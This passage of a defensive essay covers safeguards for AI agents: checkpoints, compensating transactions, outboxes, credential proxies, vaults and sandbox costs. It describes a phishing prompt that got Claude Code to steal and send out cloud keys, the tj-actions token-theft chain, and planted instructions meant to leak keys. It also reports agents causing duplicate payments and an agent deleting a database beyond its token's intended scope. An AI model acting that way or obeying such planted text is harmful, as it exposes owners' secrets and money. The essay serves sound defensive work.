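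An ordinary program that saved the number before the crash will send it again. An agent may instead rewrite the whole request with a made-up new number, such as 7042, and the bank will then treat the request as a new payment. The agents in the experiment did this, although the simulated bank checked for duplicates. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output doesn't guarantee the same request, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

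The number therefore has to come from the software around the model. That software can create a number when the user approves the payment, save it in the checkpoint, and attach it to every attempt to make that payment. It shouldn't calculate the number from the recipient and the amount, because two genuine payments of $500 to Bob would then look like one. It can also check recent payments with the bank before the restored agent continues.

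Zheng and colleagues propose a more general defense for services that don't accept such numbers. A program outside the agent would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as an earlier one, the program would return the earlier result. If it differed in substance, for example by naming a different recipient, the program would block it until somebody explicitly chose a new course. They haven't built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

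A restore can also give an agent back an approval it has already used. In the same experiments, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected them. As with the payments, the record of past actions has to be stored where the restore can't change it.

Sent email has no equivalent of a refund. The message is on somebody else's server, and the recipient may already have read it and acted on it. The sender can follow up with a correction, but that doesn't remove the original. A company that sends email for its customers could prevent a second copy by refusing a request whose number it has already received, but that doesn't help if the first email was a mistake.

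### Compensating actions

A refund is a compensating action, one that offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The idea comes from database research. A database normally completes a transaction in full or not at all, and often locks the data involved until the transaction finishes. A transaction that lasts for hours or days can therefore keep others waiting for the same data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and preparing a compensating transaction for each in case the series fails partway.

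If the steps are T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and C₁ compensates for T₁, C₂ for T₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences. Either every step succeeds,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Unlike restoring a saved copy, compensation reverses only the agent's own change. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations and an agent adds one, making 101. Three other customers then book seats, making 104. If the agent's trip is cancelled, restoring the saved figure of 100 would also erase the other three bookings. A compensating transaction instead subtracts one, leaving 103.

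Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to restart from a save-point, which is much like a checkpoint. Suppose the system saves its state after T₁, completes T₂ and then crashes. It runs the compensating transaction C₂ before restarting from the save-point, so the sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, T₂, T₃ and so on. If T₂ is the payment to Bob, he receives $500, returns it and receives it again, so he ends up with $500. The agent that paid him twice had restored its state without running the compensating transaction.

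They pointed out that a crash may destroy the program needed to run the compensating transactions, and suggested storing those transactions in the database beforehand. This matters even more in a disposable environment, because deleting the virtual machine also deletes any list of refunds and cancellations needed for cleanup that is stored only there.

Standard database recovery also has no way to undo a completed transaction that turns out to be wrong for reasons outside the system, as *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* notes. Agents are likely to expose this gap. When an agent books a valid ticket to the wrong city, no software has failed, so nothing triggers a recovery and somebody has to notice the mistake.

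*GoEX* (2024) applied this kind of recovery to language models. It proposed letting a model act, then having the user check the result and undo it if necessary, with limits on the damage an action could do. This can be easier than approving a command in advance, because the user can see what happened. But like restoring a checkpoint, it works less well when the user takes days to notice a mistake.

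Later systems automate more of the work. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one unit. The task becomes final only if it meets its conditions; otherwise, the system rolls back or offsets its effects. *POLAR* (2026) describes two related designs. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if the result is bad. *POLAR* objects that the owner of either system can't inspect how actions would be undone before the agent takes them, so she may discover that a compensation is missing or wrong only when she needs it.

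The compensating actions can also fail. A refund that fails halfway must be retried, and the retry could refund the customer twice. Restate, which makes software for running long workflows, therefore advises developers to make every compensating action safe to repeat and to allow for cases where the booking to be canceled no longer exists.

Compensation also can't undo what happened in the meantime. While the agent held its seat, the airline may have told another customer that the flight was full, and the agent's later cancellation doesn't help that customer.

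### Holding actions back

An owner can avoid many of these problems by delaying outside effects until somebody has checked the work. The simplest way is to let the agent write a draft that a person sends. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) automates the delay for an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the bookings immediately because they can be cancelled, though perhaps for a fee. When the agent tries to send the email, Atomix holds it and reports that the email is queued. If all the bookings succeed, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

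In a test with 500 emails that should go out and 500 that shouldn't, Atomix sent only the right 500. This depends on tools being labeled correctly. If somebody had marked the email tool as reversible, Atomix would have let it send emails immediately.

Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 retail customer-service tasks and gave every tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 tasks correctly with no stray effects, while six alternatives, including compensation on its own, did so in 0% to 7% of tasks. But simply replaying the work from a checkpoint essentially tied with Atomix, succeeding in 16 tasks. On this evidence, holding actions back is worthwhile mainly for tasks with irreversible steps.

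*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses the delay to examine a task's actions together. In its example, an agent investigating a breakdown reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message for the staff on duty. Each step looks normal, but the message may contain the key. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it traces where the contents came from, then releases or discards everything.

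In Cordon's test, all 45 risky workflows broke the rules when run without protection. Imitations of existing defenses stopped 14 of them, and Cordon stopped all 45. With only 45 cases, Cordon's true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. Cordon also can't take back a message once it has been released.

A check at the end could also give people something better to judge than a stream of permission prompts, since Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands. But if the agent needs a customer's reply before it can continue, somebody has to release the email first, so holding messages until the end works much better for a final confirmation than for a negotiation.

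For databases, the equivalent of a draft is a private branch, a writable copy that starts with the same contents as the original. With copy-on-write, the branch stores only what the agent changes. If the agent deletes every table in it, the owner can throw the branch away. If the work is good, she applies the changes to the original. Applying them is easy when the agent has added a column, but hard when customers have been changing the same records in the meantime, as with the airline seats. The branch may also contain real customer data, which the agent could disclose. And the branch protects the original only if the agent has no other way to reach it, such as the token at PocketOS.

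Delayed deletion is useful when an agent has to work on the original data. The system hides a deleted item but keeps it for a set period, as Railway now does with storage volumes and iCloud did with the Davidovs' photographs. Somebody has to notice the loss before that period ends, and the agent must not be able to empty the trash or shorten the delay. The system also has to keep the old version of any file the agent overwrites.

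## How should an agent be given credentials?

An outbox can hold back an agent's email only if the email passes through it. Someone who has copied the developer's credential can use her accounts from another computer, where none of her safeguards apply. Deleting the virtual machine removes only the copy stored there. The service the credential belongs to will accept any other copy until the credential expires or someone revokes it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, says attackers have recently been stealing secrets from automated builds and then publishing malicious packages from their own machines.

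### Scope, lifetime and exposure

Three properties determine how much harm a credential can do. Its scope is what it permits, its lifetime is how long it works, and its exposure is whether the agent, or any code running beside it, can read it. Each can be good while the others are bad:

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key in a file on the developer's laptop | Often broad | Usually until somebody revokes it | Readable |
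| Token issued for one run | One project | Minutes or hours | Readable |
| Key that a proxy holds outside the sandbox | Whatever she granted | Possibly years | Not readable |

Resetting the machine doesn't change any of these properties. NHI Management Group, which writes about the security of machine accounts, argues that a microVM containing long-lived production credentials can be harder to defend than a weaker sandbox with narrow, temporary ones. That seems right for theft, because a thief who already has the credentials doesn't need to break out of the microVM.

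### The phished prompt

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a phishing email as part of an internal exercise. It looked like a routine request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the file where Amazon's command-line tools keep cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how well other phishing prompts would work.

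The model's defenses didn't help because the user had asked for the action. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

Suppose the employee had run Claude Code in a disposable virtual machine, copied the keys into it, and deleted it as soon as Claude finished. The keys would already have been sent out in a single web request, and the company would still have had to revoke them and find out whether anyone had used them.

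Anthropic names two boundaries that would have worked. A limit on file access would have kept Claude from reading the keys, and an egress rule would have blocked the request whatever it contained. The file limit protects keys more reliably, since data can leave through a permitted destination, as it did in the Cowork leak. The egress rule covers more, because it also protects files that Claude has to read. But if the task requires access to a cloud account, hiding the key file stops the work unless Claude can use the account without reading the key.

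### Disposable machines, lasting secrets

Software developers faced this problem before they used agents. The GitHub Actions service runs a project's tests and other routine tasks whenever somebody changes the code. Each job usually runs on a new virtual machine, called a runner, which GitHub discards afterward. The project's owner lists the steps in a file called a workflow, and many of the steps are actions, ready-made components that other people maintain. One popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects.

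On March 14, 2025, an attacker replaced the GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files with a version that searched the runner's memory for credentials and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the project is public. The runners were deleted on schedule, but the logs and the accounts that the credentials gave access to remained.

More than 23,000 repositories (stored projects) used the action, according to the security companies Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42, *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*) and Endor Labs (Stiliadis, 2025). Far fewer leaked anything, because a repository was at risk only if its workflow ran while the malicious version was in place. According to Open Source Security (2025), which interviewed Stiliadis, Endor Labs used GitHub's interfaces to find repositories that used the action, check when they had run it and look for exposed secrets. Endor Labs found that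 218 repositories, about 1% of those using the action, had leaked secrets.

Most of the leaked secrets were tokens that GitHub creates for a single run. Endor Labs researcher Henrik Plate, quoted in Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, says that these expire when the run ends, so an attacker has to use them before then. SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* gives their lifetime as 24 hours. Either way, a token found in an old log would be useless. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, thinks the attacker's choice to print secrets in logs made them hard to collect in time.

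The other leaked credentials were more dangerous. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* lists credentials for Docker Hub, npm and AWS, which can keep working for months. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) told owners to replace every exposed secret immediately. GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets it had found and could confirm that only 1% still worked. It credits the owners' quick response, though many of the tokens would have expired anyway.

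Short-lived runners protected nobody here. What made many of the leaks harmless was the short lifetime of the tokens.

The attack depended on long-lived tokens. Unit 42 traced it to November 28, 2024, when a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java programs, put a personal access token in a workflow to get around a technical problem. The attacker stole the token on December 6 by proposing a malicious change, which the workflow ran. The token still worked 95 days later, on March 11, when the attacker used it to give a new account access to another SpotBugs repository. Through that account, the attacker stole a second maintainer's token, which also covered a separate project called reviewdog. The attacker then altered reviewdog code that a tj-actions workflow used, and so obtained a third token with permission to change tj-actions/changed-files.

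Unit 42 doesn't know why the attacker waited three months. One of its hypotheses is that the attacker was watching for a valuable target, because the first target, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, began using the action only on March 7. If the stolen token had expired in December, the attacker could not have waited. The second token's scope mattered as much as its lifetime, because it let the attacker get from one project into another.

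### Tokens issued for one run

The simplest remedy is to give each run its own token. When the developer starts her agent, software outside the sandbox requests a token from GitHub that covers one repository and expires in an hour. The agent uses it to download the code and upload the fix. A token stolen at a random moment during that hour will work for another 30 minutes on average, whereas the SpotBugs token worked for at least 95 days after it was stolen.

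Claude Cowork similarly gives its virtual machine a session token with less power than the user's own credentials. Anthropic designed the token so that it can be revoked without revoking the user's credentials.

Even half an hour is enough time for an automated attack, which can use a token within seconds. Plate notes that an attacker could also pause a workflow to keep its token alive, although nobody saw this happen in the tj-actions case. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* (2024) describes another attack in which the attacker must use a token before it expires. In that case, workflows saved GitHub tokens in files that anyone with read access to the project could download.

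An agent on a long task needs new access tokens as the old ones expire. Many services issue a refresh token, a second credential used only to obtain new access tokens. If the refresh token is also in the sandbox, a thief can copy it and keep renewing access, so the software that handles renewal has to run outside the sandbox.

A token's effects can also last after it expires. The SpotBugs attacker used one to add an account, which would have kept its access after the token expired. Anthropic similarly worried that someone who stole the tokens in a container in its early version of Managed Agents could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. A token for a single run shouldn't be able to create accounts, other tokens or new agents, however soon it expires.

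### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

A proxy can keep the agent from ever holding the credential, an arrangement Anthropic recommends in its guide to deploying agents securely. The agent sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it. The proxy can also log every request.

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted from end to end, so a proxy normally can't read a request or add a credential to it. The owner can solve this by making programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The programs then encrypt their traffic for the proxy, which decrypts it, adds the credential and encrypts it again for the destination. Alternatively, she can give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the request itself. This avoids the certificates but requires a tool for each service.

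According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, programs in a Docker Sandbox see only a placeholder for the key, such as "proxy-managed". A proxy on the developer's computer overwrites the part of the request that carries the key, inserting the real one. The real key can still come back in a reply, for instance if a service repeats the request in an error message. For one type of secret, the proxy searches replies and masks any match, but Docker warns that it can't recognize every form, such as a key split across two fields.

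The proxy can also run a command on the developer's computer to fetch a key when it needs one. Docker tells users to keep any script the command uses outside folders that the sandbox can change. Otherwise the agent could edit the script, and the proxy would run the agent's code on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox.

### The Managed Agents vault

Anthropic offers a ready-made version of this for Managed Agents. A vault holds the credentials of one end user, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how an agent can use one without seeing it. For a key to Notion, a service for shared notes, the steps are:

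1. The customer stores the key in the vault under the name NOTION_API_KEY and lists api.notion.com as the only destination that may receive it.
2. When a session starts, the service puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox under the same name.
3. The agent runs a program that reads the placeholder and sends it to Notion as though it were the key.
4. Where the request leaves the sandbox, the service checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the key.

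If a planted instruction persuades the agent to send NOTION_API_KEY to a stranger's website, the stranger gets the placeholder.

The customer can still undo this protection by leaving a default setting unchanged. A web request has headers, which usually carry the key, and a body, which carries the content. Unless the customer specifies otherwise, the service replaces placeholders in both. An attacker could then get the agent to write the placeholder into a shared Notion page, and the service would replace it with the real key when sending the request. Anthropic points out that agents often assemble the body from material they are working on, so replacing placeholders only in headers limits where the key can end up.

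Some credentials don't fit this design. AWS requires a program to sign each request with its secret key, without sending the key. A program in the sandbox would sign with the placeholder, and AWS would reject the request. So this mechanism can't replace the file of AWS keys that Claude sent out in the phishing exercise. OpenAI, whose own vault has the same limit, advises customers to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation. Docker does something like this for SSH, a common way of connecting to Git servers. A program on the developer's computer keeps her private key and signs data sent from the sandbox.

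Other services accept the hidden key and return a temporary token for later requests. That token arrives in the sandbox unhidden, so Anthropic recommends exchanging the key outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

Replacing a leaked key is fairly easy. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a running session picks up the new value on its next call, while with OpenAI's vault the customer has to start a new session. But OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from the vault doesn't revoke the key itself with its provider. If somebody has copied the key, the owner has to cancel it with the provider.

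### Why Anthropic didn't rely on narrow scope

The early version of Managed Agents kept credentials in the same container as everything else, so to get them an attacker only had to plant an instruction that convinced Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic fixed this by making the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. It could have narrowed what each token could do instead, but it argued that this would be safe only if its engineers had correctly judged what Claude couldn't do with limited access, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

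Relying on a token's narrow scope is risky because its owner may be wrong about what it permits. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, thought his token could only manage domain names, but an agent used it to delete his database. Even an owner who knows exactly what a token permits may not foresee how a capable agent could combine those permissions.

But the same objection applies to a hidden token. An agent that can send requests through the proxy can do anything that the token and the proxy's rules both allow, including things nobody thought of. If Crane's token had been in a vault that permitted requests to Railway, the agent might have sent the same deletion request with a placeholder, and the proxy would have added the real token. Anthropic's change prevents a thief from using the token without going through the proxy, but someone still has to decide what the agent should be able to do with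 it.

### Theft and misuse in Git

Suppose the developer lets her agent upload its repair to GitHub. Git keeps separate lines of work in branches. Her company releases whatever is on the main branch, and the agent is supposed to put its repair on a branch called fix-test.

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a cloud sandbox and connects it to GitHub through a Git proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Git in the sandbox uses a limited credential. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the upload, including whether it goes to the permitted branch, before attaching the real GitHub token.

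Without the branch check, the agent could overwrite the main branch and never see the token. Each protection covers a different mistake or attack:

| What the agent tries | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Sending the GitHub token to a stranger | Keeping the token outside the sandbox |
| Changing another of the developer's projects | A token that covers only one project |
| Overwriting the main branch | The proxy's branch check, or branch protection |
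| Pointing an existing release at harmful code | A proxy rule or GitHub rule that covers release tags |
| Putting harmful code on fix-test | Review before anyone runs or merges it |

Branch protection is a GitHub setting that rejects changes to a branch unless they meet certain conditions, such as a colleague's approval. It is useful even if the proxy already checks the branch, because GitHub applies it to requests from anywhere. It still works if somebody steals the token or the proxy has a flaw, as Anthropic's did in the Cowork leak.

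The conditions placed on a credential have to work in practice. In the tj-actions attack, the attacker put harmful code into a proposed change from a trusted automated account, and the project merged it automatically. The attacker then moved the project's version tags, the labels that other projects use to request a particular release, to point at that code. A rule that protected only the main branch would not have covered the tags.

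A tutorial from the chip maker NVIDIA shows the reverse arrangement. The user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation and asks Claude Code to upload a script. The token is valid, but the upload fails because the sandbox's default policy lets the agent only read from GitHub. This prevents misuse from inside the sandbox but leaves the token exposed. If the token leaked, a thief could use it on another computer to upload whatever the token permits, because those requests wouldn't pass through NVIDIA's proxy.

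An agent that can ask the developer's computer to sign its work can't steal her signing key, but it can get her signature on harmful code. Deleting the sandbox stops it from requesting more signatures, but the existing ones remain valid.

### Disposable authority

Keeping the credential outside the sandbox makes deletion more effective. If the agent can use GitHub only through the proxy, deleting the sandbox and canceling its session cuts off the agent's GitHub access, and nobody has to work out which keys the agent read.

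A token issued for one run gives more protection, because it expires even if nobody notices a problem. The SpotBugs maintainer's token was like one of Bias's pets. Somebody had set it up by hand to solve a particular problem, and it stayed in use until an investigation forced its replacement. Short-lived tokens make permissions disposable too. Each run gets new permissions from a trusted source, and the service stops accepting them afterward, just as each new machine starts from a clean image. Like deleting a machine, letting a token expire can't reverse a payment or retrieve a file that the agent sent while the token worked.

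The trusted source then becomes the thing to protect, because whoever controls it can issue or use everyone's credentials. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models, among the tools that can add credentials to requests. Endor Labs reports that investigators linked a compromise of LiteLLM to an earlier breach of Trivy, a security scanner. In that breach, attackers collected credentials from automated build machines, which gave them a way into organizations that had never used Trivy.

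## What does each approach cost?

Issuing a new token takes one request, but replacing a virtual machine means starting a new one, downloading the project and installing its packages. If the developer deletes her machine after every run, the next run has to wait for these steps. She can shorten the wait by keeping spare machines ready or starting from a checkpoint, but then she pays for idle machines or storage. Deleting the machine also erases any working state she didn't export, such as a half-finished test run.

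Restricting the agent mostly takes people's time. The developer has to answer permission prompts, and somebody has to update the rules as the project changes. Rules that are too strict also stop useful work. A missing rule does no harm until the agent does what the rule would have prevented, and then the damage can exceed all the other losses combined. Restriction looks cheaper than it is because almost none of this appears on a cloud provider's monthly bill, which does show most of the cost of disposable environments.

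### How virtual machines became cheap

AWS's Lambda service runs customers' short programs on demand. At first it used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, and virtual machines to separate the customers. Giving every program its own virtual machine would have been safer, but ordinary virtual machines took seconds to start and used a lot of memory.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how AWS solved this with a new program for running microVMs, mainly by leaving out features. QEMU, the usual program on Linux, can imitate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB ports, and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker imitates only a few devices and has about 50,000 lines. It starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, and one server can create up to 150 of them a second. The operating system inside has to be small too, since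 the standard Ubuntu kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds to start in the same tests.

Firecracker's memory savings mattered as much as its time savings. QEMU used about 131 megabytes for each virtual machine on top of the machine's own memory, while Firecracker used about three. Lambda's smallest programs had 128 megabytes each, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 4,000 of them with QEMU and about 8,000 with Firecracker.

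AWS released Firecracker as open source in 2018, and E2B, Vercel and Fly.io now use it for their agent sandboxes. In June 2026 AWS (2026) introduced a version of Lambda for code written by users or AI models. It gives each user or job its own microVM.

Even though microVMs take few resources, AWS Lambda, as of 2020, reused each one for later calls to the same program and replaced it within 12 hours. Data the program kept in memory could therefore still be there for the next call.

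Disposability also saved AWS some maintenance. AWS installed security updates by replacing servers with new ones built from an updated image. Its engineers had learned over a decade that updating many servers in place leaves them with slightly different software from one another.

### Starting and setting up

Providers now advertise very short start-up times but measure different things. In the table below, Daytona's figure is the company's own claim, which InfoQ (2026) reported. Blaxel's comes from *Everyone says computers now*, in which Fly.io compares its product with its rivals'. The others come from Google Cloud, *Code And Let Live* and Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* (2026).

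| Provider | Time | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Blaxel | Under 25 milliseconds | Resuming a machine from standby |
| Daytona | Under 90 milliseconds | Creating a container |
| Google Cloud | 200 milliseconds or less for 90% of requests | Handing over a sandbox that is already running |
| Fly.io | 1 to 2 seconds | Creating a durable machine |
| Cloudflare | 2 seconds | Restoring a backup of a project and its packages |
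| Cloudflare | 30 seconds | Starting a sandbox, downloading the same project and installing its packages |

An agent can't repair a test on an empty machine, so the 30-second figure is the most realistic one for a first run. Starting the machine takes up very little of that time. Starting Cloudflare's sandbox 100 milliseconds sooner would shorten the whole process by only 0.3%. Larger projects take longer, and Cloudflare's *Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK* (2026) reports that downloading a project and installing its packages can take minutes.

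### Standby pools

A provider can hide these delays with a standby pool of machines prepared in advance. When a request arrives, Google Cloud assigns a machine from the pool instead of starting one from scratch.

Agache and colleagues estimate the size of the pool with Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

average number of machines in preparation = requests per second × seconds to prepare each machine.

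If eight requests arrive each second and a microVM takes an eighth of a second to start, the pool needs one machine on average. Agents need much larger pools because their machines take longer to prepare. Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times during an eight-hour working day, and each machine takes three minutes to set up. That is about 0.35 requests per second, so the pool needs about 63 machines on average (0.35 × 180 seconds), and more for busy periods.

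Agache and colleagues put memory at about 40% of the cost of a typical server, so an idle machine that keeps its memory but gives up its processor should cost about 40% as much as a busy one. This saving depends on somebody else being able to use the processor in the meantime. AWS can count on that because its customers are mostly unrelated and seldom all need the processor at once, but a company whose agents all work on the same project can't, since the agents may all start running tests together.

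To be useful, the pool also needs machines prepared for particular projects. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co, a spare copy of Ubuntu saves a fifth of a second of starting time but none of the 40 seconds a project's packages might take to install. But many projects run too rarely to justify a prepared machine.

### Paying only while the agent works

The machines themselves are cheap. E2B's default sandbox costs about 10.9 cents an hour, according to its page *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* E2B bills by the second and charges nothing while the sandbox is paused.

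Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of eight cents an hour for Managed Agents, which doesn't apply while the agent waits for its user. In its example of a one-hour coding session, the machine accounts for eight cents of the 70.5-cent total, or about 11%. The rest pays for the text the model reads and writes.

An agent's machine is often idle while the model generates its next step. E2B charges for reserved processor capacity whether or not the agent uses it. Cloudflare charges only for the processor time the agent uses. Fly.io stops charging for processor and memory once a Sprite goes to sleep. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, repeats Fly.io's estimate that a four-hour coding session would cost about 46 cents at launch prices. Willison discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work.

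A suspended machine can still cost money. AWS, for example, charges for storing a suspended microVM's memory and disk. Pausing can also be slow. *Everyone says computers now* estimates that E2B takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory to pause a machine, so a 16-gigabyte machine would take about a minute.

The provider also has to recognize when nobody needs the machine. From outside, an agent waiting for a long answer from its model looks much like one whose user has left. Deleting a machine by mistake may destroy hours of work, but if the provider never deletes any, somebody has to pay for the abandoned ones. tianpan.co recommends first suspending machines that seem abandoned, because a mistake then only causes a delay while the machine resumes.

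### Ten thousand runs

Suppose the company with 10,000 daily runs starts every run on a new machine at $0.10 an hour. Three minutes of set-up per run adds up to 500 machine-hours a day, which costs $50, or half a cent per run.

Now suppose the company restricts its agents by requiring approval for some commands, and that each run produces ten prompts. If a person spends five seconds on each, the prompts take 500,000 seconds a day, or about 139 hours. That is full-time work for about seventeen people, and at a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour it would cost about $6,900 a day. Five seconds is also barely long enough to read a command, and too short to think about what it might do.

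If the company installs the packages once, saves a checkpoint and restores it for every run, it can replace three minutes of set-up with the two seconds Cloudflare needs to restore a backup. Restricted permissions can also take less time. The operating system sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, and a similar reduction at this company would save 117 hours a day.

| Measure | Time per day | Cost per day |
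|---|---|---|
| New set-up for every run | 500 machine-hours | $50 |
| Restored checkpoint for every run | 5.6 machine-hours | $0.56 |
| Ten prompts per run | 139 hours of human attention | $6,900 |
| 84% fewer prompts | 22 hours of human attention | $1,100 |

These figures leave out the cost of waiting, which could change the result. If the runs take place overnight, a three-minute delay does no harm. But if a developer waits through every set-up, the company loses 500 hours of employees' time on top of 500 hours of machine time. At $50 an hour, the employees' time costs $25,000 a day, more than three times the cost of the prompts. A checkpoint can save at most $50 on the machines, so its main benefit is the shorter wait.

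Permission prompts also cause delays of unpredictable length. An agent that asks for permission just after the developer leaves for lunch may do nothing for an hour.

The company also has to make a new checkpoint whenever a project's list of packages changes. For 20 projects whose lists each change once a day, this would take an hour of machine time and cost ten cents a day, plus storage.

The comparison also slightly favors disposable machines, because a new machine doesn't replace every approval. Somebody may still have to approve an agent's request to publish a release or email a customer. But for damage inside the machine, disposable machines are very good value. At half a cent per run, a new machine pays for itself if it prevents a $5,000 loss once in a million runs.

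### What rules cost to maintain

Rules take little work to maintain for a program that always does the same thing. AWS runs Firecracker itself inside a second sandbox, which permits only 24 kinds of system call and 30 kinds of device command. AWS could make that list because it wrote Firecracker and knows what the program does.

Agache and colleagues cite a study which found that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 kinds of system call to run without problems. A coding agent may install almost any of Ubuntu's software, so a list of allowed calls as short as Firecracker's would stop it from working, while a list long enough for everything would provide less protection. This tradeoff was one of AWS's reasons for choosing virtual machines over containers. A program in a virtual machine can use every feature of that machine's own kernel, so nobody has to decide which features the program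 needs.

Automated approval greatly reduces the time people spend answering prompts, but somebody has to sort out its mistakes. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If the company used it for the 100,000 actions that would otherwise need a prompt each day, it would wrongly block about 400 of them at the same error rate. At five minutes each, sorting these out would take 33 hours, compared with 139 hours for answering every prompt. The actual time would probably be lower, because an agent can sometimes find another permitted way to do the work.

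The cost of a missing rule, such as one that would have limited PocketOS's token, is the hardest to budget for because a company mostly has to guess how likely the loss is.

### Creating a sandbox only when needed

Starting a machine for every session is wasteful when the agent doesn't always need one. In the early version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, every session began in a container. The service had to start it and download the project before the model could produce anything, even if the user only wanted to ask a question.

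After Anthropic moved the control loop out of the container, Claude could begin immediately and request a sandbox only when it had code to run. Anthropic reports that the median time to first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

Those figures measure how soon the agent starts to respond, not how soon it finishes. In the test repair, Claude would still have to wait for a sandbox before running the test, but the user would see a response sooner. The service also wouldn't create sandboxes for sessions that never run code.

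Cloudflare engineers Carey and Carroll argue in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* that the world has nowhere near enough computing capacity to give every user's agent its own container. They propose running most of an agent's work in isolates, lightweight compartments that run JavaScript and start and stop very quickly. The agent would use a container only for jobs that need a full Linux system, and the isolates and containers would work on the same files. They aim to need a container for less than 10% of the work.

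Cloudflare has sold isolates for years, so it has an interest in this argument. Agache and colleagues rejected this kind of isolation for Lambda because it can't run arbitrary Linux programs. They also warned that running several customers' code in a single process makes it harder to prevent attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behavior. Isolates would be a better fit for an agent that edits documents than for one that has to run a test written in C++.

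### Are ephemeral sandboxes obsolete?

Owners delete ephemeral sandboxes after each job. Kurt Mackey of Fly.io declared these sandboxes obsolete in January 2026. His main complaint was that agents waste time rebuilding their tools, and he also objected that they lose their working state and run into time limits. He saw no reason for an agent to start with a new computer for every change to a program, since human developers don't. He proposed using the durable machines that Fly.io sells, which can be restored in one second. According to *Turn And Face The Strange*, Fly.io has since made these machines the company's focus.

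Rebuilding time is a weak reason to give up ephemeral sandboxes, because restoring a checkpoint removes most of it. In the example above, restoring a checkpoint before each run reduced set-up from 500 hours to less than six. Mackey acknowledges that snapshots can solve the problem but thinks a durable machine makes them unnecessary. Yet checkpoints are one of his product's main features, and Willison describes using them to get something close to an ephemeral sandbox by saving a clean checkpoint, running untrusted code, and then restoring the checkpoint.

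Losing state is a better objection to disposable environments. Developers who use them often have to set up databases and file storage outside the sandbox, and some agents save their progress in "plan files" for the next session. Mackey considers this work a waste of effort, but it makes the machine safe to lose, as it did for Managed Agents.

Time limits affect few agents. Mackey himself guessed that 99% of runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes. He gave the exception of an agent that took much longer because it wrote documentation by testing Fly.io's programming interface one example at a time. Many providers now allow sessions of several hours or more. For example, a sandbox on E2B's paid Pro plan can run for 24 hours before it has to pause, and E2B says that pausing and resuming it resets the limit.

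Mackey has a stronger case when an agent maintains a program that people are already using. If the agent and the program share a durable machine, the agent can read the program's error messages and fix faults as they appear. An agent whose machine is deleted after the code is written needs another way to get those messages.

### Compromises that accumulate

A durable machine keeps an intruder's changes as well as the owner's. Suppose one run in 1,000 compromises the machine, for instance by installing a tampered library, and nobody notices. If the company builds a new machine for every run, only 0.1% of runs take place on a compromised machine. If it reuses one machine, the probability that the machine is compromised by the end of run *k* is 1 − 0.999^k, which grows with every run.

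Using the same 10,000 daily runs and three minutes of set-up, the company would face this choice:

| When the company resets the machine | Runs affected by a compromise | Set-up time per day |
|---|---|---|
| New machine for every run | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| New machine after 20 runs | 1% | 25 hours |
| New machine after 200 runs | 9% | 2.5 hours |
| Clean checkpoint restored for every run | 0.1% | 5.6 hours |

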